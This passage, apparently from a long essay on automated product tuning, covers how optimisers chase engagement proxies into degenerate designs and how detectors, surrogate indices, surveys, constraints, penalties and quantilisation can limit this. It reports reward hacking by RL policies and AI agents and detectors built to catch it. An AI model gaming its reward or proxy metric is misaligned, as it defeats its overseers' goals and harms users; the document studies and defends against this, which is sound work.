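Overgrid, a board-game project, describes how playtests exposed faults that its automated research had missed. Its software ran large numbers of games between AI players, with repeatable starting positions, confidence intervals and checks for unfair advantages. Human playtesters noticed that one AI player had missed an obvious capture, that another was ahead but failed to end the game, and that games ran far longer than they did at a table. The developers corrected the rules for captures and endings before trusting any more automated results. This research was on AI players, not engagement,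 but the weakness is the same. The software measured who won and wasn't set up to check whether the play made sense.

Overgrid treats a player's remark as "a lead, not proof". The developers save the exact position, work out what the AI player could have done instead, and test the explanation in new games. A product team could do the same by saving the parameters and the session whenever a tester says something feels wrong. Expert testers gave OpenAI such a lead before the GPT-4o update.

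The rarer a fault is, the more testers it takes to find it. If a fault affects 30% of users, eight randomly chosen testers have a 94% chance of running into it at least once. If it affects 2%, as the harmful advice did in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, their chance is 15%, and a team would need about 150 testers to raise it to 95%. Testers can also run into a fault without noticing it, as they did with the hidden force in Flappy Bird.

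### Automatic detectors

In 2022, Pan and colleagues proposed automated detectors that compare a new policy with a *trusted policy*, one that a person has checked and found acceptable. At regular steps in a simulation, the detector measures how differently the two policies would act. A large difference suggests reward hacking.

The detectors worked on some tasks and failed on others. Pan and colleagues scored three detectors on five tasks by the probability that a randomly chosen bad policy looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, where guessing gives 50%. The scores ranged from 45.2% to 88.9%, and every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. On the pandemic task, one detector scored 45.2% and another 88.1%, and a user would not have known beforehand which to trust. Each task had only 10 to 23 policies. With products, a detector could also flag an excellent new design,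 because it too differs from the old one.

Newer detectors have better scores. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) analysed more than 15,000 training episodes and reports that its detector caught 81.7% of the reward hacking and that 78.4% of its alarms were correct. Experts found reward hacking in 21.3% of the episodes they checked. If the accuracy figures apply at that rate of hacking, the detector wrongly flags about 6% of episodes without it. With the same error rates on product designs of which only 1% were degenerate, about seven in eight alarms would be false.

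*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) describes a small model trained to detect reward hacking in records of AI agents doing computer tasks. It reached 94.7% on the same kind of score that Pan and colleagues used, but only 62.1% when the researchers removed the agents' written reasoning. Retraining it on records without the reasoning raised the lower score to 76.3%. A similar model might be useful for checking the proposals of the agents that run experiments at YouTube or Kuaishou. But a bandit algorithm leaves no reasoning to read, and an agent told to raise watch time isn't cheating at its task when it does so.

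Neither of these newer detectors was built for tuned products. Microsoft's model of search success is closer to what a product team needs, because it tests for failure in users' experience and doesn't depend on how the tuner behaves.

### What outside auditors need

A company may not look for a fault that makes it money, or may find one and keep quiet. Outsiders can do some checks without its help, as the Twitter audit showed.

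Slow harm is much harder to detect from outside the company. If an auditor recruited 806 people, as that audit did, and split them into two equal groups, they could reliably detect only a fall in retention of about ten percentage points or more. The company can look for a fall of 0.4 points because it can compare hundreds of thousands of users. Outsiders know about the one-month result of Facebook's quality experiment from an internal document in an online archive.

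To check whether a tuner has chosen a degenerate design, an auditor would need:

- the tuner's objective, its parameters and their ranges, with a record of any changes;
- the results for every design it tried, including the rejected ones and any metrics that the company dropped;
- a record of which users the company assigned to each design at random, with their later activity;
- permission to survey or test a sample of those users.

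The last item matters most when the company has never measured the purpose. Years of play-time records won't show whether children can place 20 on a number line, but a learning test given to a random sample of each design's users could. Auditors can do most of this without knowing who the users are. The company could run the calculations on its own computers and hand over only totals, as long as the auditor chooses the totals and can check how the company produced them.

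## Can a better objective solve the problem?

If a company finds one bad design, the tuner can still find another, because its objective is the same. The obvious remedy is to give it a better objective. Companies have tried this in live products, using predictions of long-term outcomes, proxies fitted to past experiments, and surveys. Two other ideas are mostly theoretical: making wellbeing the objective, and having the software treat its stated objective as evidence of the intended one.

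### Predicting next year from this week

Most long-term outcomes arrive too late for a tuner to use. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, estimate them early by combining several short-term measures, called *surrogates*. Their method needs a new experiment, which records the surrogates but ends before the outcome is known, and a set of past records with both the surrogates and the outcome. The past records supply the *surrogate index*:

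μ(s, x) = average outcome of past users with surrogates s and background x

effect of a new design = average μ under the new design − average μ under the old one

In the simplest version, this means multiplying the design's effect on each surrogate by a weight from the past records, then adding the results. Suppose the outcome is the score on an end-of-term test, and the surrogates are minutes of play and accuracy in the first week. Suppose also that in the past records, each extra minute is associated with 0.5 more points on the test, and each extra percentage point of accuracy with 0.4 more. A design that adds two minutes and one percentage point of accuracy would then have a predicted effect of 1.4 points.

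Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme at four sites in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and built the index from the other three. Using only the first six quarters of data, their estimates came close to the programme's real effects over nine years. For average employment, the standard error was 35% smaller than with the real long-term data.

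The method assumes *surrogacy*, meaning that once you know someone's surrogates and background, knowing which design they had does not help predict their outcome. It also assumes that the link between surrogates and outcome is the same in the new experiment as in the past records.

A tuner can easily break both conditions. If it enlarges the targets in the number-line game and children play for four minutes longer, the index predicts a gain of two points. But a child who hits every target gets no corrections, so those four minutes may teach much less than four minutes did in the past records. Adding accuracy as a surrogate wouldn't have exposed this, since accuracy was almost the same at every target size in the first experiment. Athey and colleagues give a similar example, in which clicks on informative advertisements predict purchases but clicks on clickbait don't. They recommend using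 more surrogates, such as time spent on the seller's website. That helps, but a tuner may also raise the added surrogates without increasing purchases.

An engineer can deliberately break the link between a short-term measure and the long-term one it predicts. At a workshop reported on by Sigerson and colleagues, a participant described a company finding that engagement at seven days predicts engagement at 60 days, and then sending everyone a notification every seven days. Seven-day engagement would rise, but it would no longer predict 60-day engagement as it had before.

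The weights can also be wrong from the start. People with a lot of free time use an app more this week and are more likely to be using it next year, so past records exaggerate how much this week's use causes next year's. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such hidden causes make surrogate-based estimates too high. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a correction for hidden traits of users, but it won't help when the design itself changes what a minute of play is worth. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment at Pandora, a music service, where estimates from ordinary user data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

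The small standard errors can then give false confidence, because they account for chance variation but not for a false assumption. Athey and colleagues prove that no test on the two data sets can show whether the assumptions hold, so a company has to run at least a few long experiments to find out.

The record in live products is better than these objections might suggest. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared rules for choosing which customers to target. After the first month, estimates from a surrogate index matched the effect on actual 18-month revenue, and a rule based on the index beat the company's existing practice. Rules based directly on revenue over one to six months had no detectable benefit. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), a study at Netflix, concludes that short tests are worth some loss of reliability because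 a company can run more of them. At the workshop, people from two companies with such indices said that launch decisions mostly agreed with the long-term results, but participants found it hard to beat the simplest surrogate, the short-term value of the same metric.

These successes came from testing changes that people proposed, and a search that optimizes the index aggressively may do worse. They also concern revenue and continued use, which can include use that people regret.

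### How Google measured people learning to ignore ads

Google's work on search ads is the best-documented case of a company changing its objective to include an effect that develops slowly. Showing more ads on a search page gets more clicks at first, but if the ads are poor, people gradually learn to ignore them, which the researchers call *ads blindness*.

The initial jump in clicks makes this learning hard to measure, since it is large and shifts with the seasons and with other changes to the system. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, found two ways round this:

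- *The post-period.* One group sees extra ads for a few months while another sees the usual number, and then both see the usual number. If the first group still clicks less, the cause must be what they saw earlier.
- *The daily comparison.* Every day, Google picks a fresh random sample of people who normally see the usual number of ads and shows them the extra ads for that day only. It compares them with people who have had the extra ads for months. Both groups see the same kind of page, so any difference comes from their past experience.

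The daily comparison lets researchers follow the learning as it happens. Across ten changes to the ads system, people's willingness to click approached a new level roughly exponentially.

To see why this matters for a tuner, suppose that extra ads raise clicks from 100 to 110 per thousand searches at once, but people eventually become 15% less willing to click:

clicks after t days = 110 × [1 − 0.15 × (1 − e^(−t/60))]

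With these invented numbers, a two-week test still shows about 107 clicks, a large gain. After eight weeks the gain is gone, and clicks eventually settle at 93.5, well below where they started.

Hohnhold and colleagues then built a model that predicts the learned effect from short-term measures, and used it to set a long-term objective for the ads system. The main influence on the learned effect was the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, which *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) defines by the relevance of the ad and the quality of the page it leads to. In 2011, Google changed its ad auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on mobile search by about half over two years, which the researchers say was good for both users and the business.

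This is good evidence that a better objective can reverse a tuner's decision, since a short test would have favoured more ads. It is weaker evidence about users' welfare, because the study measured willingness to click, and the summary gives no figure for the benefit to users. The model also came from very few studies, each lasting about three months, and changes to the page's appearance were much harder to predict. A tuner that controlled the appearance could make ads look more like search results. People might then click more without having found better ads, and they might take longer than three months to learn to avoid these ads. At Pandora, the effects of changing the number of ads could more than double between two months and one year.

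Users don't always want fewer ads, either. Stanford GSB's *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads* describes an experiment in which people used a search engine less when it showed fewer of the most prominent ads, and the drop lasted. The researchers inferred that people had liked the ads. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) gave 1,810 Facebook users a browser extension and found that hiding 82% of the ads raised time on the site by only 6%. Removing the targeting reduced long-run engagement, which supports Google's view that the quality of ads matters as well as the number.

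### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

A company that has run hundreds of experiments can check which short-term metrics moved in the same direction as its north star, or main long-term metric. But a good proxy for the north star needs two qualities that tend to conflict. It should be *sensitive*, so that an ordinary experiment can detect a change in it, and it should agree with the north star. Clicks respond to almost any product change but are a weaker guide to the north star than return visits, which hardly move in a week.

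Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, put both qualities into one formula:

proxy quality = r / √(1 + noise / signal)

Here r is the correlation, across experiments, between the true effects on the proxy and on the north star. Noise is the variance of the measurement error in the new experiment, and signal is the variance of the true effects on the proxy.

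Suppose return visits correlate at 0.9 with the north star and clicks at only 0.5. In a small experiment, the noise might be eight times the signal for return visits but only 0.44 times for clicks. Return visits then have a quality of 0.30 and clicks 0.42, so clicks are the better guide. With 100 times as many users, the noise shrinks a hundredfold, and return visits become the better guide, with a quality of 0.87 against 0.50 for clicks.

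The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment. This complicates automated tuning, because a tuner that tries many designs at once has fewer users for each. The wider the search, the more the formula favours sensitive metrics that agree less well with the north star metric.

Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, applied a related method at Google. They examined 70 metrics in over 300 experiments on a recommendation system, with daily active users as the north star metric. The short-term value of daily active users agreed best with its later value, but it was the least sensitive metric. They searched for weighted combinations of metrics that couldn't be made more sensitive without agreeing less with the long-term north star, and picked one.

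They then tested the new proxy on more than 500 later experiments. It gave a statistically significant result 8.5 times as often as the short-term north star. When the long-term north star changed significantly, the proxy did so 72% of the time, compared with 40% for the short-term north star. The proxy never pointed significantly in the wrong direction in these experiments, although Zito and colleagues have seen that happen in under 1% of experiments elsewhere.

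Those results from a live product are impressive, but "long-term" here means the last week of a 30-day experiment. A team using a proxy fitted to 30-day results could have approved the Facebook feed with fewer quality terms, because that feed reduced activity only in the longer run.

Both methods also assume that future experiments will resemble past ones. This is reasonable when engineers keep making similar small changes, but much less so when a tuner creates the experiments, because the tuner searches for designs with unusually high proxy scores. If 0.5% of 5,000 possible designs raise the proxy and lower the north star, a search for the highest proxy score may well end on one of those 25. Zito and colleagues refit their proxy every five or six months and recommend a long-term holdout that covers every launch based on it. The holdout would reveal a bad design only after many people had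 used it.

Past experiments can also mislead when one group happens to contain keener users. Its clicks and return visits will both be higher, even if the design had no effect. Sigerson and colleagues note that this makes metrics appear linked even in fake experiments where nobody's product changed. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random, then measure the proxy in one half and the outcome in the other. Missing data on bad designs is harder to make up for. Companies usually stop harmful experiments early, so they know less about what predicts long-term harm than about what predicts long-term gain.

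*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) suggests using both metrics in the final decision:

score = a × effect on the proxy + (1 − a) × effect on the north star

The weight a depends on how good the proxy is and how precisely the experiment measures the north star. In simulations, blending the two metrics led to better decisions than using either alone. In a large experiment, the north star would outweigh a bad proxy, which helps only if the north star is itself a good goal.

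### Inferring value from behaviour

The methods so far need an outcome that the company already trusts. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, ask how to rank posts by whether the user values them, which nobody observes. They treat value as a hidden yes-or-no variable, V, and estimate

P(V = 1 | everything the user did with the post)

To do this, they need an *anchor*, one action with a known meaning. On Twitter they used the "See less often" button and assumed that people hardly ever press it on a post they value.

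The simplest version of the idea assumes that users never press the button on a post they value and are equally likely to press it on any post they don't. Suppose they value half of all posts and press the button on 0.1% of all posts. Then they must press it on 0.2% of the unvalued ones. If they press it on 0.12% of the posts they click and 0.04% of the posts they retweet, then 60% of clicked posts are unvalued (0.12/0.2), but only 20% of retweeted ones are. A retweet is therefore much better evidence of value than a click. The full model also allows for combinations of actions and for some actions making people more likely to press the button.

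Milli and colleagues ran the model on data from millions of Twitter users. It ranked a retweet as the strongest evidence of value, then a reply, then a click. That order is plausible, and it came from the data, whereas Facebook's staff chose weights by hand when they made an emoji worth five likes. Milli and colleagues assessed the model qualitatively because engagement figures couldn't show whether it measured something better than engagement. Their assessment doesn't show whether a feed that maximised the model's score would be better for its users.

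A tuner could raise the score by finding posts that people don't value but also don't bother to reject. If it controlled the layout, it could also make the "See less often" button harder to find. Fewer people would press it, and a model that kept the old assumptions would wrongly infer that they valued the posts more. The anchor also misses problems that users don't see themselves. In the later Twitter audit, readers were happy to keep seeing hostility towards the other political side, so few would have pressed the button on it.

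### Asking people

A tuner that relies on asking users directly needs a lot of answers. If ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1, detecting a difference of 0.05 points takes about 6,400 answers per design. If 1% of people respond, the company must show the question 640,000 times for each design, or 32 million times to compare 50 designs. Surveys also interrupt people, and some require payment. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes a live news recommender whose team keeps its surveys short by asking one question per topic, and is still looking into whether it must offer incentives. Surveys do reach "passive" readers, whose clicks and likes are weak evidence of their satisfaction.

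Companies survey a small sample of users and train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered, as YouTube does. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes the same approach for short videos. Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests. Its earlier rules for guessing interests were right about only 48.3% of the videos they identified as matches, while the new model is right about 63.2%. Facebook now uses the model's predictions to rank videos in the feed. In a test with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

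The better ratings are encouraging, but the model had learned to predict answers to the same question that people were asked. OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update had the same weakness. Asking a different question, such as whether people were glad they had spent the evening on Reels, would be a stronger check.

People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. The usual correction gives more weight to answers from groups that rarely respond. If 4% of heavy users answer but only 1% of light users do, each light user's answer counts four times as much. This works if the light users who answered resemble those who didn't, but not if the annoyed ones close the survey or have already left the app.

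Companies must also choose which survey question to ask. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three questions on a large social platform, each with more than 58,000 responses from 18 countries. The first asked whether the video matched the viewer's interests, the second whether it was worth their time, and the third how likely they were to return for more posts like it. Adding the answer to the third question raised a model's accuracy from 78% to 83% in predicting whether viewers would return the next day. Neither of the other questions made a significant difference.

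The Meta researchers therefore built their ranking model on the question about returning. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error nearly as large. Reports of bad content fell by 1.36%, and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%. These two declines suggest that viewers saw fewer videos they disliked.

But the company chose the question because it predicted use. Someone can believe that a video wasn't worth their time and still expect to come back for more. For that person, the question about time is closer to the true objective, but the company's test didn't count that in its favor. A survey chosen this way is partly a self-reported engagement metric. Bakhshi and colleagues say that their results don't establish any long-run value to users.

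Other recent trials have the same difficulty. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a seven-day test in which a model trained on questionnaires improved both questionnaire results and watch time. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) added a correction for biased satisfaction labels to that model and one other, and also reports gains on every metric after seven days. However, it lists retention, viewing and actions such as likes and comments as its measures of satisfaction.

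Satisfaction and engagement rose together in all these trials, which is encouraging because it means there was room to improve both. But the trials can't show what a company would do if viewers were happier with a feed and watched it less. Facebook did once accept a fall in time spent, but when a company publishes only the trials that raised both measures, outsiders can't tell how often the two conflict.

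### Wellbeing as the objective

A company could ask people how their lives are going instead of asking about one video. *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) favours wellbeing as an objective for AI systems and explains what makes it difficult. Lomas, who ran the number-line experiments, co-wrote it.

Researchers disagree about what wellbeing is. Some define it as pleasant feelings and satisfaction with life, and others as something closer to personal growth or purpose. The right definition may differ between a video service and a discussion forum, and goals within one definition can conflict, such as autonomy and social connection. Automated tuning also requires continuous measurements, but much of what researchers know about how technology affects people's lives comes from small interview studies. If a person's wellbeing changes, the cause could be the product or almost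 anything else in their life.

The most serious problem for tuning is that wellbeing changes slowly, while optimisation runs in fast cycles. LinkedIn's tuner, for example, recalculated every hour. If each round had to wait three months for a change in wellbeing, 30 rounds would take seven and a half years, and the product would have changed many times by then. The effects are probably also small, and detecting a change of 0.02 standard deviations takes about 40,000 survey respondents per design.

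A company could get results sooner by asking users about their mood today, but the tuner would then favour whatever cheers people up by this evening. It might drop a difficult lesson that a learner would be proud of in a year. It could also raise the average reported mood if unhappy people stopped answering. The nearest thing to a live trial of a better objective is Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" score, which rewarded comments and emoji.

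It would be more practical to copy Google's work on ads and use slow studies to find which fast measures predict wellbeing. But the result would be a surrogate index, with the same weakness if a tuner optimized for it. Turning off autoplay, by contrast, doesn't require an hourly wellbeing score. Van der Maden and colleagues include autoplay among the things a service like Netflix can change outside its algorithm, along with the measures its board looks at.

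### Treating the objective as a clue

All these proposals give the tuner a new number and have it maximise that number as if it were exactly right. *Inverse reward design* drops that assumption. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) defines the problem as inferring the true objective from the stated proxy, the situation the designer had in mind and a set of possible objectives. The reasoning is ordinary Bayesian inference:

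P(true goal | stated proxy) ∝ P(stated proxy | true goal) × P(true goal)

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains the key assumption that a designer tends to choose a proxy that leads to good results, as judged by the true goal, in the setting where they developed it. The proxy is therefore good evidence of what the designer wants in that setting, but much weaker evidence of what they want elsewhere.

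The game with ten units of effort shows how this could help. The studio's designers had built versions with one, two and three units spent on ease, and a tuner that maximises ease picks the version with three. Three units is the best choice if the studio cares only about ease, and also if it cares equally about ease and teaching, so the stated proxy fits both goals. The proxy is evidence against the studio caring only about teaching, because three units would then be the worst choice.

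The software now has two plausible goals. To choose cautiously, it could calculate each design's gain over the three-unit version under both goals, then pick the design whose smaller gain is highest. This rule picks five units on ease, which is in fact the best design. It rejects putting all ten units on ease, which would do very well under the first goal but lose about 1.2 units of value under the second.

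The example works only because "ease and teaching" was on the list of possible goals and the software could calculate how much each design taught. If nobody had listed or measured teaching, the method could not guard against designs that teach little. It can restore an attribute that a designer left out of the score, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, but not one that is missing from the data. It also requires knowing which designs the staff had in mind when they chose play time, and companies may not record this.

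Later work tries to get more information from the designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate proxy for each setting, then infers one goal that would explain them all. A studio might write one proxy for classrooms and another for children playing at home. According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the original experiments found less reward hacking, and the system can ask a person about the cases where it is least certain. Researchers developed these methods for robots and other artificial agents, and there seems to be no published trial on a product tuned for engagement. A studio trying one would have to decide who answers the system's questions, since a teacher and a sales manager could give it different goals.

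## Can limits on the optimiser solve it?

A studio that can't write a better objective can still restrict how the tuner optimises the one it has. It can shrink the design space, rule out designs with bad side effects, penalise distance from a design that people trust, stop the search early, or have someone approve the winning design. These limits reduce the damage from a flawed proxy without correcting it, and each gives up some possible improvement. Some offer a much better trade-off than others.

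### Bounds on the design space

The simplest limit is a range for each parameter. If the designers of the number-line game cap the target at 10% of the line to either side, the tuner cannot widen it to 20%, however much play data it has. In the ten-unit game, a cap of five units on ease would stop the tuner at the best design, but the studio would need to know roughly where that design is. A cap of three units would hold the game's value at 4.38, below the best design's 4.47, and a cap of eight would let the value fall back to its starting point of 4.24.

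Limiting each setting separately doesn't rule out bad combinations. Suppose the studio allows targets that extend up to 20% to either side and up to three attempts at each question. Either maximum might be fine alone, but with both, a child who clicks at 20, 50 and 80 will hit every submarine without reading the number. The studio could prevent this with a rule about the combination, such as requiring that a player who ignores the number miss at least half the questions. It can check that rule by arithmetic before any child plays.

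Bounds also exclude good designs that nobody expected, and finding those is one of the main reasons to use a tuner.

### Constraints inside the search

A constraint limits results instead of settings, for example by requiring that children gain at least three points on a learning test. Nobody knows in advance which designs will meet this requirement, so the tuner has to learn this while it runs.

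Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments*, do this by extending expected improvement, the rule that scores each untested design by how much it might beat the best one so far. The tuner fits one model to the objective and another to each constraint. It then multiplies:

constrained EI = EI × P(constraint 1 met) × P(constraint 2 met) × …

The "best so far" now means the best design that meets every constraint. The multiplication assumes that the objective and the constraints vary independently.

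In the earlier example, the tuner chose a much larger target, with an expected improvement of 1.5 points, over a slightly larger one, with 1.1. Suppose the model now gives the much larger target a 40% chance of meeting the learning constraint and the slightly larger one a 95% chance. Multiplying each expected improvement by its chance gives scores of about 0.6 and 1.0, so the tuner tests the slightly larger target.

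Noise makes constraints harder to apply, because the tuner can't be sure which tested designs meet them. One existing program accepted a design as the best so far only if it had at least a 99% chance of meeting each constraint. With noisy data there was often no such design, so the program ignored the objective and looked only for designs that would meet the constraints. Letham and colleagues avoid this by averaging over plausible true results for both the constraints and the objective.

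They tested the method on a live ranking system at Facebook with six parameters. The first batch had 31 configurations spread across the design space. The tuner then proposed three more, and one of them met the constraint and beat both the existing system and everything in the first batch. The case was hard because the objective and the constraint had a strong negative correlation. However, this was a single run, and the paper doesn't name either metric. In the test on Facebook's web servers, the typical configuration had a 77% chance of meeting the memory limit in the random first batch and an 89% chance among those the tuner chose.

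One drawback of this method is that the first batch has to include some designs that violate the limit, so that the tuner can learn where the limit lies. In an educational game, real children would be playing those designs.

In the ranking test, the tuner's proposals lay close to the limit, as expected from the first theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. An attribute missing from the proxy falls to its minimum, and a constraint only raises that minimum. If the ten-unit game must keep a teaching value (√t) of at least 2, the tuner stops at six units on ease, and the true value is 4.45. If the floor is 1, it continues to nine units, and the true value is 4.00. A team should therefore set each limit at a level it would accept as the outcome. It should also measure the limit from a fixed starting design, because if each tuning run may lower learning by 1% from the current design, ten runs can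 lower it by almost 10%.

Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only replace the problem of designing a reward with the problem of choosing the constraints and their weights. That is partly true, and someone still has to measure learning. But a floor is often easier to agree on than a weight. For example, a teacher may be certain that pupils shouldn't learn less than they did last year without knowing how many seconds of play should count as much as one point on the test.

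### Several objectives and a human choice

A tuner can also track two objectives without combining them, and give people a shortlist of designs. It drops any design if another is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. The remaining designs form the *Pareto frontier*.

In the invented game from the discussion of detection, four successive changes raised play time from 60 seconds to 97. The second change gave 74 seconds and a learning gain of 3.7 points, the third 85 seconds and 3.1 points, and the fourth 97 seconds and 2.2 points. These three designs make up the frontier, because the second beats the two earlier designs on both measures. Choosing among them means deciding how many seconds of play a point of learning is worth. Someone who values a point at more than about 18 seconds should pick the second change, and someone who values it at less than about 13 should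 pick the fourth. A tuner with a single weighted score would have made the same choice without showing it to anyone.

Letham and colleagues report that when the choice will have lasting effects, teams often prefer to pick the final design by hand, using their own understanding of the trade-offs and the uncertainty.

The shortlist grows quickly as measures are added. If 100 designs have unrelated scores on two measures, about five will be on the frontier on average. With five measures, about 44 will be. The tuner has then ruled out only a little over half the designs, and whoever picks from the rest may fall back on the measure they know best, which is probably engagement.

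### A penalty for leaving a trusted design

People choose a proxy because it tracks the true objective for the designs they already know. Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a limit on the search, by penalising the optimiser for moving away from familiar behaviour. They prove that the penalty can guarantee an improvement in a goal that nobody has written down:

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

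Both gains are relative to a trusted policy, which for a product could be the mix of designs that a company has used and is happy with. The two σ's are the standard deviations of the true reward and the proxy within that mix, and r is the correlation between them there. The last term, χ² (chi-squared), measures how far the new policy is from the trusted one. For a choice among designs it is

χ² = sum of (new share² / trusted share) − 1

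The true objective is guaranteed to improve if the proxy rises by more than the penalty. The penalty is small when the proxy is good (r near 1) or when little has changed.

In the ten-unit game, suppose the trusted mix splits players equally among the designs with one, two and three units on ease. The correlation in this mix is 0.996. If the tuner gives everyone three units, the proxy rises by 1.17 standard deviations and χ² is 2, so the penalty is 0.12. The bound guarantees a true gain of at least 1.05 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 1.09. If the correlation were 0.5, the penalty would be 1.22, which is more than the proxy gain, so the bound would not guarantee any true gain.

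The rule blocks both the best design, which has five units, and the terrible design, which has ten. Both have a trusted share of zero, so χ² is infinite for each and doesn't distinguish between them.

To train a policy, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract λ√χ² from the proxy, where λ = σ_proxy√(1 − r²). These are the true rewards in their five simulations, where higher is better:

| Task | Trusted policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
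|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty prevented reward hacking in all five. In traffic and insulin it also captured about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved. In the pandemic simulation it captured only 11%, so safety there meant staying close to the starting point. The figures are somewhat flattering, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward. A team that could do that would have less need for a proxy. (In the chatbot case, the "true" reward was a larger model's judgement.)

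The penalty's effect also depends on what it compares. Chatbot developers usually penalise changes in a model's actions. In the insulin simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time was very similar to the trusted policy by that measure, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The penalty in the table also compares the situations that the two policies lead to. Penalising changes in actions alone gave no improvement over the trusted policy in either the insulin or the pandemic simulation.

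### Preparing for the worst plausible goal

Liu and colleagues take a more pessimistic approach. They consider every possible true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy under the trusted policy, and train a policy to do as well as it can under the worst of them. If g is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the policy maximises

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

This is also a tighter lower bound on the true gain. In the example where everyone gets three units, both the bound and the true gain are 1.09.

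They compared their method with that of Laidlaw and colleagues on the same five tasks. Theirs had the better worst-case score on all five, but it is designed to maximise that score. Its true reward was higon two tasks (pandemic and insulin) and lower on the other three, because guarding against goals that nobody turns out to have can lower performance on the real one. In this comparison, the older method's true reward on the pandemic task ended slightly below the trusted policy's, which counts as reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' own definition.

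Both methods need a value for r, and a bad choice can do worse than keeping the trusted policy. Liu and colleagues trained their policy with nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. In the tomato garden, where the trusted policy scored 5.96, values from 0.2 to 0.6 scored between 6.65 and 8.24. At 0.1, and at 0.7 and above, the score fell to about 1 or lower. In the traffic simulation, only two of the nine values beat the trusted policy. Liu and colleagues chose r by the worst-case score, which doesn't require knowing the true reward. But they acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose it.

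### From trained policies to product settings

The bound applies to products unchanged, because choosing a design for each user is a simpler problem than controlling a car. When each choice stands alone, comparing actions is the same as comparing situations. This isn't true of software that adjusts a product for the same person day after day, because small changes, such as one extra notification, may add up to a large change over a year. Such software should compare the situations users end up in, for instance how many hours a week they spend in the app.

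Estimating r is harder. A team has to measure the true objective across its trusted designs, and it may have few of them. Liu and colleagues suggest calculating a confidence interval for r and using the lower end to be cautious. If 100 designs give an estimate of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.63. If ten designs gave the same estimate, the interval would include zero.

The infinite penalty is the other obstacle, since every new value of a continuous setting is a design that nobody has used. A team could instead penalise distance between the settings themselves, for example by maximising

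√e − λ(e − 3)²

in the ten-unit game, where three units is the trusted design. With λ = 0.05 the tuner stops at 5.2 units, very near the best design. With λ = 0.01 it still goes all the way to ten. This version is easy to add to any tuner, but the guarantee is gone, and only a measurement of learning would show which λ was right.

### Stopping early

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulated content feed, stopping the optimiser when utility levelled off would have kept nearly all the benefit. But developers can't tell from the proxy when to stop. A fixed budget of rounds, or a target such as "10% more play time", limits how far the tuner can go wrong, but developers have to guess where to set it.

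Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose pausing the optimiser regularly so that a person can look at the current state and change the proxy. In the ten-unit game, the studio might let the tuner raise ease for a few rounds, notice that teaching has fallen too low, and have it raise teaching for the next few. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in theory, this produces value even if the optimiser behaves as badly as its instructions allow, but the person has to be able to see what has become scarce.

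### Choosing at random from the good designs

*Quantilisation* is a less obvious way to limit the search. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed it as an alternative to maximising. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those people would be likely to take. It ranks them by the proxy and picks at random from, say, the top 10%.

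Suppose designers sketch 1,000 plausible versions of a game, and only one is degenerate, but it has the highest proxy score. A maximiser will choose it, while a quantiliser that picks at random from the top 10% has a 1 in 100 chance of doing so. Taylor proved that this quantiliser's expected harm is at most ten times that of picking at random from all the versions, whatever the proxy fails to measure. For a quantiliser that uses the top 1%, the limit is 100 times.

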